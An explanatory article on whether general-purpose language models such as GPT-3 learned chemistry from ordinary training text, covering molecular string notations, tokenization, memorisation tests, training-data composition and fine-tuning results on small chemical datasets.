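# Have general-purpose language models learned chemistry from ordinary text?

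## Molecules as text, and what "learning chemistry" could mean

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Companies such as OpenAI train these models on enormous collections of writing, most of it from the web. A general-purpose model is one whose makers did not select that writing for chemistry. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of characters, so anyone can ask such a model about a molecule in an ordinary sentence. The answers are sometimes good, but it is much less clear what the good ones are based on.

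The question took its present form in 2022, when Jablonka, Schwaller and Smit asked in *Is GPT-3 all you need for machine learning for chemistry?* whether GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights (adjustable numbers), could predict the properties of molecules and materials after a little further training, "without pre-training on a chemistry-specific dataset". Earlier language models for chemistry had typically needed training on large chemical collections, such as reaction databases or protein sequences. GPT-3's training text did contain some chemistry. In *Using GPT-3 for chemical research*, a University of Jena article in Lichtgedanken, Jablonka said that the model's answers were usually limited to what Wikipedia offers. The 2024 journal version of the paper, *Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry*, suggested querying such models to draw on "the collective knowledge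 encoded in these foundation models". A good prediction score does not by itself show that the model used any such knowledge.

### Writing a molecule as a string

A molecule consists of atoms and the bonds between them. SMILES, a notation David Weininger devised in the 1980s, writes both as a single line of text. A program moves from atom to atom and prints each element's symbol. It leaves out most hydrogens and single bonds, writes `=` for a double bond and `#` for a triple one, and puts side branches in parentheses. For a ring, it breaks one bond and prints the same digit after the atoms on either side, so cyclohexane, a ring of six carbons, becomes `C1CCCCC1`. Lower-case letters mark atoms in aromatic rings, where electrons spread around the whole ring, so benzene is `c1ccccc1`.

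The walk can start at any atom. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, has two carbons and an oxygen in a row, so it can be written as `CCO`, `OCC` or `C(O)C`. Chemical software usually picks one of the valid strings by a fixed rule, and chemists call the result the canonical SMILES. Different programs apply different rules, so the same molecule can have a different canonical SMILES in each.

SMILES also has rivals. Baker, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Molecular String Representation Preferences in Pretrained LLMs*, compare several, and illustrate them with dichloromethane, a solvent with one carbon, two hydrogens and two chlorines:

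| Notation | Dichloromethane |
|---|---|
| SMILES | `C(Cl)Cl` |
| SELFIES | `[C][Branch1][C][Cl][Cl]` |
| InChI | `InChI=1S/CH2Cl2/c2-1-3/h1H2` |
| IUPAC name | dichloromethane |

Every SELFIES string corresponds to a valid molecule, which helps programs that generate new ones, but the strings are harder to read. The second `[C]` in the table stands for the length of the branch rather than a carbon atom, because it follows `[Branch1]`. An InChI is written in layers, with the formula first, then the bonds between numbered atoms (chlorine 2 to carbon 1 to chlorine 3), then the hydrogens. The IUPAC name combines the word parts *di-*, *chloro-* and *methane*.

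These differences matter for any test of a language model, because one notation can state information that another leaves implicit. For octane, the name gives the number of carbons, eight, in *oct-*, and the InChI gives it in `C8H18`, but in the SMILES string `CCCCCCCC` the model has to count them. Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025), in *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, also describe SMILES as failing to preserve locality, meaning that bonded atoms can be far apart in the string. The first and last carbons of `C1CCCCC1`, for example, are bonded to each other in a ring. The matching digits mark that bond, a convention the model has to learn from examples.

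### Where a general tokenizer cuts

Before a language model processes a text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into pieces called tokens and replaces each with a number. General tokenizers mostly build their vocabulary by merging the character sequences that occur together most often in a large sample of text. Common English words therefore end up as single tokens, while a SMILES string is split into whichever common sequences its characters happen to match.

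*The Tokenization Bottleneck* (Kalamkar, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of `COC(=O)c1ccc(C)cc1`, which a chemist sees as a methyl ester group, `COC(=O)`, attached to a ring that carries one extra carbon. The tokenizer of Llama 3, a general-purpose model from Meta, splits the string into `C`, `OC`, `(=`, `O`, `)c`, `1`, `ccc`, `(C`, `)`, `cc`, `1`. This breaks the ester into several fragments, and the token `)c` joins the end of the ester to the first atom of the ring. The SMILES strings in the paper's collection had a median of 41 tokens each. After the researchers added nearly 17,000 frequent chemical fragments to the vocabulary, the median fell to 10, and the tokenizer split the example string between the ester and the ring, as a chemist would.

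Other cuts produce ambiguity. GPT-4o's tokenizer ends the string `NNc1nncc2ccccc12` with the token `12`, which here means "close ring 1 and ring 2", not the number twelve. Baker and colleagues report that GPT-4o miscounted the carbons in this string, though it got the atoms right when given the name, phthalazin-1-ylhydrazine. The letters `Sc` can stand for a sulfur bonded to an aromatic carbon or, inside brackets, for the metal scandium. Wadell, Bhutani and Viswanathan (2024), in *Tokenization for Molecular Foundation Models*, found that this ambiguity occurs more than half a million times in PubChem, a large public database of compounds. Tokenizers built for chemistry avoid some of these problems by cutting atom by atom. But many have no token for rarer atoms and mark them "unknown", while general tokenizers can encode any string.

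How much poor tokenization matters depends on the task. Kalamkar and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 further on a mixture of chemical and general text, once with the old vocabulary and once with the extended one. When asked for the product of a chemical reaction, the model with the old vocabulary gave the exact molecule in 201 of 4,062 cases, and the model with the extended vocabulary did so in 2,507. The extended vocabulary did not help with predicting solubility in water. The typical error was 5.42 with the old vocabulary and 5.68 with the extended one, both far worse than the 1.95 of the model before any chemical training. Baker and colleagues tried a simpler remedy on GPT-4o, breaking up the SMILES strings with spaces, commas or written-out bonds. The solubility error was 0.93 for plain SMILES and rose slightly in all three cases. Poor tokenization therefore clearly hampers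 a model that must write out a molecule exactly, but there is much less evidence that it limits the prediction of properties.

### Training a model and judging its predictions

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, and the training algorithm compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts the model's weights. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct token is already in the text.

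Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of one task. To predict solubility, a researcher might prepare a few hundred questions that each contain a molecule's SMILES string, with the molecule's measured solubility as the answer. Training on these examples changes the model's weights and specialises it in that task.

In-context learning does not change the model's weights. The researcher writes a prompt containing solved examples followed by an unsolved one, which the model then completes. A prompt with no solved examples is called zero-shot.

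An embedding is a list of numbers that a model uses internally to represent an input. Training tends to give similar embeddings to things that occur in similar contexts, so the embedding for chlorine should be closer to the one for bromine than to the one for sodium. Researchers can feed the embedding of a whole molecule string to a simple statistical method to find out what information it contains.

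Conventional chemical machine learning uses other representations of molecules, such as fingerprints and graphs. A fingerprint is a list of numbers that records which small substructures a molecule contains, which makes it easy to compare two molecules by counting the substructures they share. A graph neural network takes atoms and bonds as input and passes information along the bonds, so it never has to learn from a string which atoms are neighbours.

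Methods like these serve as baselines for judging a model's score. A baseline can also be very crude. In *Beyond Benchmark Accuracy*, Su, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to predict reaction yields from a description of the ingredients. The models' average errors ranged from 32 to 56 percentage points, whereas predicting the mean yield every time gives an error of 22 points.

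Four kinds of score come up repeatedly. When the answer is a category, such as soluble or insoluble, accuracy is the share of correct answers. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one category dominates. For example, if 30 molecules in 1,000 are active against a virus, a program that always answers "inactive" is 97% accurate. F1 corrects for this by combining *p*, the share of the model's "active" answers that are right, with *s*, the share of the truly active molecules that the model finds, as 2*ps*/(*p* + *s*). F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and the program that always answers "inactive" scores 0.

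When the answer is a number, the mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and measurement. The solubility errors above are root mean squared errors, which are similar but give large misses more weight. Chemists usually record solubility as the base-10 logarithm of moles per litre, so an error of 1 means the predicted solubility is off by a factor of ten. Correlation measures how closely predictions and measurements follow a straight line, where 1 is a perfect line and 0 is no linear relation. It ignores scale and offset, so a model whose every prediction is three units too high can still reach 1. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) uses correlation because its experiments deliberately rescale the values.

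### Four claims of rising strength

Saying that a model "has learned chemistry" may mean that it can recall property values, has found patterns in strings that happen to predict them, can read structures, or has learned relationships between structure and property that hold for new molecules in any notation. Solubility is a convenient property for distinguishing these abilities. The standard solubility dataset, ESOL, dates from 2004 and covers 1,128 compounds. It is part of MoleculeNet, a public collection of molecular data, so its values may well have been in the training text of any recent model.

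A model that had memorised the dataset would return the published figures exactly. Busch and colleagues looked for this in nine models from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families. Given a SMILES string and no examples, the models matched the measured solubility to three digits in 0.33% of cases. On the same test, the match rate was 96% for atomic weights, which appear all over the web, 42% for boiling points from Wikipedia, and 0.13% for antiviral measurements that appeared after the models' training. When the first digit was right, the second was also right 10.8% of the time for solubility and 82% of the time for boiling points, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

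That is good evidence against word-for-word recall of the solubility table, at least in these models. Even so, the median correlation between their predictions and the measurements was 0.78. Busch and colleagues add that approximate recall remains possible, since a model could retain that a compound dissolves poorly without retaining the figure. Recall can also depend on how a molecule is identified. *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* (2026) calls this problem a cross-identifier binding failure, in which a model retrieves a fact about a drug from its common name but not from another identifier for the same drug.

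String patterns are a more serious candidate for explaining the 0.78. Long runs of `C` usually mean an oily molecule that dissolves poorly in water, while an `O` or an `N` usually makes it more soluble. Busch and colleagues used 1,000 molecules to fit a linear formula based only on how many times each character occurs. When they disguised the strings and hid the name of the property, no language model clearly beat that formula. If the models relied on string patterns, we would expect them to score about as well as a formula that counts characters. We would also expect their scores to hold up when every symbol is replaced by a meaningless one, which Jablonka and colleagues had already tried with SELFIES in 2022.

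To show that a model relies on more than a string pattern, a test must use molecules that the pattern cannot tell apart. Ethanol (`CCO`) mixes with water in any proportion, while dimethyl ether (`COC`) dissolves only up to a limit. The two strings contain the same characters, so a model that only counts characters must predict the same solubility for both. A rule that checks for an `O` at the end of the string tells them apart, but it fails when ethanol is written as `C(O)C`.

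Structure reading means recovering a molecule's atoms, bonds, rings and functional groups from a string, however the string is written. Researchers can test it without mentioning solubility. They can ask how many carbons the molecule has, whether it contains an alcohol group, or whether `OCC` and `C(O)C` are the same substance. Correct answers on unfamiliar molecules and rearranged strings support the claim that a model can read structure. Miscounted carbons count against it, as do answers that are right only for the canonical string.

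A model can read structures well and still know little about how molecules behave. Su and colleagues described a molecule and a change to it in words, and asked for the SMILES string of the result. GPT-5.5 was right for 94% of 136 molecules from a set of candidate drugs against BACE, an enzyme involved in Alzheimer's disease. When given the SMILES strings and asked which molecules block the enzyme, it was right 51.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. The set was hard because half the molecules behave differently from a molecule with a similar structure, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

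The fullest claim is that a model has learned relationships between structure and properties that transfer to new molecules. For example, an alcohol becomes less soluble in water as its carbon chain gets longer, and an oily molecule becomes more soluble when an oxygen-hydrogen group replaces one of its hydrogens. A model that has learned this should predict the direction and rough size of such changes for compounds that nobody had measured when its training ended. It should also give the same value for ethanol whether the input is `CCO`, `OCC`, `C(O)C` or the name. Evidence against the claim would include predictions that change with the spelling, predictions that copy the known value of a similar molecule when the difference between the two should matter, and a collapse in accuracy on molecules unlike those in the training examples.

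A model can succeed on new molecules for reasons unrelated to chemistry. In *Clever Materials*, Jablonka (2026) trained conventional models to guess the authors, journal and year of publication from a material's composition. He then used only those guesses to pick out the most efficient tenth of a set of solar-cell materials. The accuracy was 0.900, against 0.899 for a model that worked from the composition directly. These scores are weak evidence of a shortcut, because a rule that rejects every material would also score about 0.90. The evidence is stronger for the wavelength at which certain molecules emit light, which the guessed authors, journals and years predicted better than the mean value did, though worse than the chemical description did. The guesses did not help predict battery capacity. Jablonka advises keeping a model's usefulness for prediction separate from evidence that it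 understands chemistry.

### What fine-tuning mixes together

If a general-purpose model is fine-tuned on 300 solubility values and then predicts the next hundred well, the same score could arise in two ways. The model may have learned enough about alcohols and hydrocarbons in pretraining that the 300 examples taught it little more than the form of the answer. Or it may have learned no chemistry in pretraining and picked up a string pattern from the examples, as any flexible statistical method would have.

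Busch and colleagues sort a model's abilities partly by where they come from. Memorised values and learned structure-property relationships come from pretraining. Two other abilities need examples in the prompt: working out a relationship with the help of general chemical background, and finding a pattern in strings of any kind. Removing the examples disables these two, which shows what the model can do from pretraining alone. Fine-tuning examples can't be removed in this way, because they have already altered the weights. Researchers can only compare the fine-tuned model with something else, such as the same network without pretraining, the same examples in meaningless symbols, or a conventional method on the same data. Jablonka and colleagues also could not analyse the embeddings of their fine-tuned GPT-3 models, because in 2022 they had access to GPT-3 only through OpenAI's interface.

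## How much chemistry is in general training text

Jablonka and colleagues were right that GPT-3 was not pretrained on a chemistry dataset. What OpenAI published about the training data supports that claim, but not the stronger claim that the model was trained on no chemistry at all before they fine-tuned it. If the stronger claim were true, the model could have learned about molecules only from the fine-tuning examples, and the result would be much more surprising.

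### GPT-3's training mixture

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3 and described its training data. The model trained on 300 billion tokens from five sources. OpenAI sampled more often from the sources it considered better, so the model went through Wikipedia more than three times but saw less than half of the available web text.

| Source | Share of training | Passes through the source | Size in tokens |
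|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages from Common Crawl | 60% | 0.44 | 410 billion |
| WebText2 | 22% | 2.9 | 19 billion |
| Books1 | 8% | 1.9 | 12 billion |
| Books2 | 8% | 0.43 | 55 billion |
| English Wikipedia | 3% | 3.4 | 3 billion |

None of these is a chemistry collection, but OpenAI described no step to remove chemistry from them. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, which OpenAI filtered by how closely they resembled high-quality reference texts, not by subject. OpenAI also searched the data for overlaps with the tests in its paper, but those were language tests, so copies of chemical datasets could have remained.

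WebText2 consists of pages that Reddit users linked to. In the version that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) describes, a link needed a score of at least three from other users' votes, whether the page was about caffeine or football. OpenAI had not released the two book collections when *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) appeared, so outsiders could not check them for textbooks.

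Wikipedia is the clearest example of chemistry in general training text. Its articles on chemical compounds usually include a box listing the compound's names, its SMILES and InChI strings, and measured values such as melting point, boiling point and solubility in water. A chemist would later pair structures with properties in the same way to write a fine-tuning example. GPT-3 may not have seen these boxes, because programs that convert Wikipedia to plain text often drop them, and OpenAI specified only that it used the English-language edition. The articles' main text would have been kept either way, and it often explains why a compound dissolves or boils as it does.

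Papageorgiou (2024), in *GPT-3 transforms chemical research*, quotes Jablonka as saying that GPT-3 "has not seen most of the chemical literature". This is consistent with GPT-3's training mixture, since much of that literature is behind journal paywalls. But GPT-3 may still have seen some of it, and Wikipedia, which Jablonka names in the same sentence, contains plenty of chemistry. Jablonka was explaining why his group fine-tuned the model instead of just asking it questions, and he had not measured its training data.

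### What open corpora contain

Outsiders cannot search the web pages GPT-3 was trained on, but they can search C4, a public corpus that Google researchers made from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. OpenAI's web text came from the same archive and covered 2016 to 2019. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) ranked C4's websites by how much text each contributed. Google's patent site came first, another patent site was in the top ten, and Wikipedia and the scientific publishers PLOS, Frontiers and Springer were in the top 25. Patents cover drugs, plastics, dyes and catalysts, so some chemistry certainly reached C4. However, according to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), even the largest site supplies only a small share of the corpus, because C4 draws on so many sites.

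The chemistry in C4 is also damaged. Google translates foreign patents by machine, and many older patents are scans that software has converted to text, with misspellings and missing words. Misspellings matter more in chemistry than in news stories because one wrong letter can turn *propanol*, an alcohol, into *propanal*, an aldehyde. C4's cleaning rules also delete every line that lacks closing punctuation or has fewer than three words. This would remove any SMILES string on its own line and most table rows that give a melting point, so C4 keeps prose about compounds but probably loses much of the tabulated data. OpenAI filtered its pages differently, so GPT-3 may have seen more of the tables.

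The Pile, a public corpus from the research group EleutherAI, deliberately includes far more science. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (*The Pile*, 2021) assembled it from 22 parts, many of them academic or professional. Full biomedical papers from PubMed Central make up 14.4% of the corpus, PubMed abstracts 3.1%, and the background sections of US patents 3.7%. Together these are about a fifth of the text. Wikipedia adds another 1.5% and the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange 5.1%. GPT-J and Pythia, two general-purpose models that chemists have also fine-tuned, were trained on the Pile, so their training text probably included a good deal of chemistry before any fine-tuning. Still, most biomedical text is not about molecular structure, and patents describe the problem in general terms in the background section and give the syntheses and measurements later.

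Gao and colleagues also produced indirect evidence about GPT-3. A language model usually predicts a kind of text better if it has trained on similar text. Bits per byte measures this as the average amount of extra information needed to get each byte of the text right, so lower is better. The researchers scored the largest GPT-3 on the parts of the Pile, along with a model with 1.3 billion weights they had trained on a sample of it.

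| Kind of text | GPT-3 (175 billion weights) | Pile-trained model (1.3 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Wikipedia | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Patent backgrounds | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| PubMed abstracts | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| PubMed Central papers | 0.65 | 0.63 |

GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, was far ahead on web pages and Wikipedia. Its lead was smaller on patents and abstracts, and it had none on full biomedical papers. The most likely reason is that its training data contained much less research writing, as Jablonka's remark would suggest. Gao and colleagues caution that a larger model may also gain more on some kinds of text than on others. The comparison doesn't measure chemistry text separately, and it doesn't show that GPT-3's training data had no research writing.

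### Counting molecules

None of these figures measures how many molecules are written out in a model's training text. Baker and colleagues came closest to a count by searching Dolma, an open corpus of trillions of tokens, for the names of the notations. They found "IUPAC" 287,949 times, "SMILES" 251,226 times, "InChI" 116,160 times and "SELFIES" 12,274 times. "SMILES" therefore appears roughly once in ten million tokens.

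The count is a poor guide to the number of molecules. A web page can mention SMILES without including any SMILES strings, and a supplier's catalogue can contain thousands of strings without mentioning the notation. Similarly, *dichloromethane* is an IUPAC name whether or not the word "IUPAC" appears with it. InChI is a partial exception because every full InChI string begins with those letters, but so does the label of the InChIKey, a shortened code for the same molecule. Baker and colleagues chose this method because no existing tool could pick out molecules by notation, and running such a tool over the whole corpus would have taken too much computation; even the simple search took about 150 hours.

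General web text surely contains some chemistry papers and textbooks, but it is unlikely to contain millions of sentences that each state a molecule and its property. *ChemPile* (Mirza, Alampara and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus that chemists built to include such sentences. It has 76.7 billion tokens, about a quarter as many as GPT-3 was trained on. More than half of them, 44 billion, come from tables of chemical data that the researchers turned into sentences, with the molecules written in several notations. Computer code contributes 18 billion tokens, scientific papers 14 billion, and textbooks, lectures and similar teaching material only 0.13 billion.

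ChemPile also allows a rough estimate of how much of the Pile is chemistry. Mirza and colleagues trained a classifier to pick out chemistry and ran it on 27 million biomedical abstracts and 5 million full articles, which yielded 3.3 billion tokens. The Pile's two PubMed collections come from much the same literature and hold roughly 35 billion tokens. If the classifier is about right, a tenth of that or less is chemistry. That could still be billions of tokens, but it would be under 2% of the Pile. The classifier's F1 was only about 0.77 on 150 hand-checked texts, and the estimate leaves out patents, Wikipedia and ordinary web pages.

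### Taking a subject out before training

The most direct test of whether this chemistry matters would be to remove it from the training text and train a model on the rest. Several groups have removed other subjects, mostly to keep dangerous knowledge out of models, and some checked whether the models got worse at ordinary science.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained new models on the rest. At the filter setting they chose, scores on ordinary chemistry and biology questions did not drop significantly. Stricter settings lowered these scores more than scores on the other harmless subjects they tested, presumably because text about weapons and text about ordinary reactions share much of their vocabulary. The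 researchers scored chemistry and biology together, so the result does not show the effect on chemistry alone.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, dropped about 8% of their pretraining documents for containing terms linked to hazardous biology. The resulting 6.9-billion-weight models did as well as models trained on the unfiltered data on a multiple-choice exam in 53 subjects outside biology. Only two of those subjects are chemistry, at high-school and college level, so even a large drop in both would barely change the average.

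Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine but deliberately kept chemistry and non-medical biochemistry. They saw no noticeable loss on science questions outside biology and medicine, though these questions again pooled chemistry with other subjects. Their work is more useful because it suggests that chemistry would be hard to remove completely. Only about 23% of the educational web documents they used contained no medical tokens, so medicine was scattered through text on other subjects, and chemistry may be too. Such traces can be enough to learn from. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English pages, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted on those pages.

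They therefore compared two ways of filtering. When they removed whole medical documents, their largest model predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. When they instead removed individual medical tokens wherever they occurred, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. If chemistry is also scattered through documents on other subjects, a model trained without chemistry documents would still learn some chemistry.

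No published experiment seems to have tested the premise directly by removing chemistry from the training text. Researchers would train one model on ordinary text and an identical one on the same text with the chemistry cut out token by token, then fine-tune both on the same few hundred molecules. If both predicted solubility equally well, chemistry from pretraining could not be what makes fine-tuning work. If the model trained without chemistry did clearly worse, some of the success would have to come from chemical text. A third model, with an equal amount of text on an unrelated subject removed, would show whether the loss came from having less to train on. Researchers could also cut only the molecule strings, to see whether a model can connect a string with what it has learned about alcohols from prose.

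Public research of this kind is rare because it is expensive and slow, says Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Results can also be hard to interpret when the models are small. Rathi and Radford's largest model had 1.8 billion weights, about a hundredth as many as GPT-3, and in early trials models of that size did poorly on medical questions when they trained on ordinary web text. With a model that small, a finding of no difference might mean only that neither version could make use of the chemistry.

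### Why newer models do not settle the question

Models from 2025 and 2026 are much better at chemistry than GPT-3 was, but we can't take their success as proof that general text is enough, because nobody outside the companies knows what these models trained on. Biderman told Fortune that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "are incredibly secretive," which she attributed to competition and worries about copyright. O'Brien and colleagues found that even the developers who mention filtering their data don't say precisely what they removed, or how much.

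Outsiders have had to infer what is in the training data from what companies release, such as tokenizers. The order of a tokenizer's merges reflects how common each sequence was in the text used to train it. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) uses this order to estimate that the data for GPT-3.5 were 63% computer code, 27% web text, 7% books and 0.2% academic articles. But a company may train the tokenizer on a different mixture from the model, and broad categories such as "web" and "books" could contain almost any amount of chemistry.

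The amount is probably large now. By early 2022, developers were deliberately adding scientific text to the training data of general-purpose models. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a model from Microsoft and Nvidia that was trained on 4.4 billion tokens of PubMed abstracts, repeated almost twice. ChemPile, a chemistry dataset, has been free to download since 2025. A filter for weapons-related chemistry and biology is also worth building only if the unfiltered data contain a fair amount of both.

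GPT-5.5's success at writing SMILES strings in Su and colleagues' test shows that the model can handle the notation, but not that it learned to do so from text with little chemistry in it, because its training data may have included millions of such strings. Failures are easier to interpret, because if a model that was probably trained on a great deal of chemistry still cannot tell which molecules block an enzyme, a shortage of chemical text is not a convincing explanation.

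Models with open training data avoid this problem, but they have not yet matched the closed ones. Baker and colleagues found that OLMo 2, which was trained on Dolma, often did worse than random guessing. Its solubility error was 4.47 with SMILES strings and 3.76 with IUPAC names, while the four larger models in the study had errors between 1.34 and 1.70 with SMILES strings, even without solved examples. Anyone can search OLMo 2's training text for a given molecule, but the model has had little success that such a search could help explain.

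## Fine-tuning GPT-3 on small chemical datasets

Two teams did most of the early work on fine-tuning GPT-3 for chemistry. Jablonka and colleagues presented three case studies at a workshop in 2022 and published a much larger set in 2024 as *Leveraging large language models for predictive chemistry*. Xie, Evangelopoulos and colleagues (2023) tried the method on 48,182 molecules in *Fine-tuning GPT-3 for machine learning electronic and functional properties of organic molecules*. Both teams found that GPT-3 could compete with methods built for chemistry, but they disagreed about small datasets. Jablonka's team saw these as GPT-3's main advantage, while Xie's team found that it fell behind the chemistry methods on them.

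OpenAI offered GPT-3 for fine-tuning in four sizes. Both teams relied mainly on the smallest, ada, so most of the results come from a much smaller model than the 175-billion-weight version usually associated with the name GPT-3. Jablonka and colleagues had found that the largest version did not improve results enough to justify its price.

### From a table to questions and answers

One of the first datasets was about photoswitches, molecules that change shape when they absorb light. Chemists hope to build them into drugs so that light could control a drug's activity. They would like to predict which wavelength a new photoswitch absorbs, but the quantum-chemical calculations are slow and require expertise.

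One molecule in the 2022 paper is `ClC1=CC=C(/N=N/C2=CC=CC=C2)C=C1`. It has two carbon rings linked by a pair of nitrogen atoms, with a chlorine on one ring. The slashes in the string show how the rings are arranged around the nitrogen pair. The paper gives the molecule's transition wavelength as 324 nanometres. A conventional method would first convert the string into a fingerprint or a graph. Jablonka and colleagues instead put the string in a question, "What is the transition wavelength of…?", and supplied the answer as text. They did this for each row of the table.

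For classification, the team divided the wavelengths into two or five classes, and the answer was the class number, such as 0 or 1. For numerical prediction, the answer was the wavelength, rounded to two decimals. GPT-3's design did not change, and it still predicted the next token. Dinh and colleagues had proposed this method earlier in 2022 for tables of any kind.

The examples have to teach the model the form of the answer as well as any chemistry. When the team trained the model with only a few passes through the examples and small adjustments, it could do worse than random guessing. They then chose one setting and kept it for all later tasks, which may have made the model somewhat less accurate but avoided tailoring the method to each test.

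### Results with ten to a few hundred examples

The 2022 paper compared GPT-3 with three other methods on the photoswitches. The first was a Gaussian process, which estimates a new molecule's value from the values of known molecules and gives more weight to similar ones, in this case those that share many substructures with it. The second was TabPFN, a network that learned to fill in tables by training on millions of synthetic ones. The third was a graph neural network pretrained on about 10 million unlabeled molecules.

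| Method | Right class, 10 examples | Right class, 300 examples | Error in nm, 50 examples | Error in nm, 350 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with IUPAC names | 0.64 | – | 27 | – |
| GPT-3 with SMILES | 0.34 | 0.66 | 50 | 21 |
| GPT-3 with SELFIES | 0.33 | 0.70 | 48 | 23 |
| Gaussian process | 0.40 | 0.78 | 27 | 14 |
| TabPFN | 0.44 | 0.71 | – | – |
| Graph neural network | 0.28 | 0.75 | 95 | 23 |

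The class scores are micro-averaged F1 scores for five classes of wavelength. When every molecule belongs to exactly one class, these scores equal the share of correct answers.

GPT-3 did best when molecules were represented by their chemical names. After ten examples, it put 64% of the molecules in the right class, against 40% for the Gaussian process. Jablonka and colleagues suggested that names help because they divide a molecule into meaningful parts. Much of GPT-3's lead came from the more common classes, since the scores are 0.34 and 0.26 when all five classes count equally, regardless of size. The lead is also less certain because the team could not find a name for every molecule, so the tests with names may have used a different set of molecules.

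With SMILES, GPT-3 did no better than the Gaussian process at any of these sizes. After 50 examples, GPT-3's error was 50 nm, barely better than always predicting the dataset's mean wavelength, which gives an error of 54 nm according to the 2024 supplement. The graph network's error of 95 nm was much worse than this baseline, so GPT-3's lead over it at this size means little.

The 2024 article extended the method to many more tasks, including solubility, the tendency to dissolve in fat, the efficiency of organic solar cells and the yields of two kinds of reaction. Several tasks concerned metal-organic frameworks, porous crystals that can trap gases. The team drew learning curves, which show how a score rises with the number of examples, and used them to estimate how many times more data a rival method needed to match GPT-3. They concluded that GPT-3 matched or beat conventional methods, particularly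 when there were few examples.

One of the clearest successes was predicting whether a high-entropy alloy, a mix of several metals in similar proportions, would solidify as one uniform phase or several. An earlier study had trained a conventional model on about 1,126 alloys, using properties of the atoms as input. GPT-3 reached the same accuracy with very few examples, and its only input was a formula such as `Ag0.05Zr0.95`.

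### Where GPT-3 fell behind

The 2022 paper described GPT-3's numerical predictions as competitive with the baselines or better. But the 2024 supplement, which covers more tasks, reports that GPT-3 typically did worse than the baselines at predicting numbers, though it sometimes came close. This is partly because a language model treats the digits of an answer as text, so training does not directly reward a near miss. If the right answer is 324, both 325 and 394 count as wrong continuations.

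The table shows the size of the gap on four tasks from Matbench, a public set of tests for materials. The dummy model in the last column makes its predictions without any information about the material.

| Task | GPT-3 | Best specialised method | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band gap, error in eV | 0.46 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| Yield strength of steel, error in MPa | 142 | 88 | 230 |
| Forms a metallic glass, accuracy | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
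| Is a metal, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.49 |

GPT-3 beat the dummy baseline by a wide margin on all four tasks, so it had clearly learned something in each case. But it had learned less than the best specialised method, even though two of the tasks were classification, which it handles better.

Other classification results were weaker still. On Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on 6,000 molecules and tested it on molecules with different core structures. The score is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen toxic molecule above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. GPT-3 averaged 0.67 in a run on five of the tests and 0.60 in a run on nine. In the 2022 paper, GPT-3 was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples to sort metal-organic frameworks into five classes by how much methane they can deliver, and it got at most 43% right. A conventional method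 that used measurements of the pores got 72% right. Pore shape strongly affects gas storage, and a material's name or text string conveys little about it.

Later models still have difficulty with numbers. *Regression with Large Language Models for Materials and Molecular Property Prediction* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 to predict the formation energies of small molecules from SMILES strings. Most predictions were close and only a few were outliers, but the average error was about 17 times that of the best graph neural network.

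### Reversing the question

The same table can also train a model to propose molecules. The researcher puts the desired wavelengths in the question and the SMILES string in the answer. Chemists call this inverse design, and it normally requires a specially built program.

Fine-tuned GPT-3 learned to write molecules as text strings, but the settings that produced more new strings also produced more invalid ones. A setting called temperature controls how often a language model departs from its most likely continuation. At temperature 0, every string GPT-3 wrote was a valid molecule, but 81% were copies from the training set. At temperature 1, the share of copies fell to 44%, but only 79% of the strings were valid. At 1.5, only 18% were valid.

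The molecules loosely matched the requested wavelengths. For the main absorption, they missed by an average of 33 nm at temperature 0 and 46 nm at temperature 1, based on wavelengths the team estimated with the Gaussian process instead of measuring. A model that has memorised the training set can satisfy many requests by returning a known molecule with about the right value, which may be why the errors grew as the model copied fewer molecules from the training set.

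In a harder test, described in the 2024 supplement, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 only on photoswitches that absorb below 350 nm and then asked for ones that absorb above it. They ran quantum-chemical calculations on a shortlist of the results, and nine of the eleven entries had calculated absorption above 350 nm. GPT-3 had produced molecules outside the range of its fine-tuning examples, which is hard to explain as recall of those examples. However, the shortlist was small and does not show how often such requests succeed.

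In another experiment, the team asked for a molecule with a certain electronic property "and Br as part of the molecule", a request that appeared nowhere in the fine-tuning data. At higher temperatures, the model wrote up to ten times as many molecules containing the requested element or group as it did without the request. The team was unsure whether the model recognised Br as an element. Bromine is also written `Br` in SMILES strings, so the model could have produced more of it by repeating text from the question, without knowing anything about bromine. Asking for "bromine" instead would have been more informative.

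### What the controls rule out

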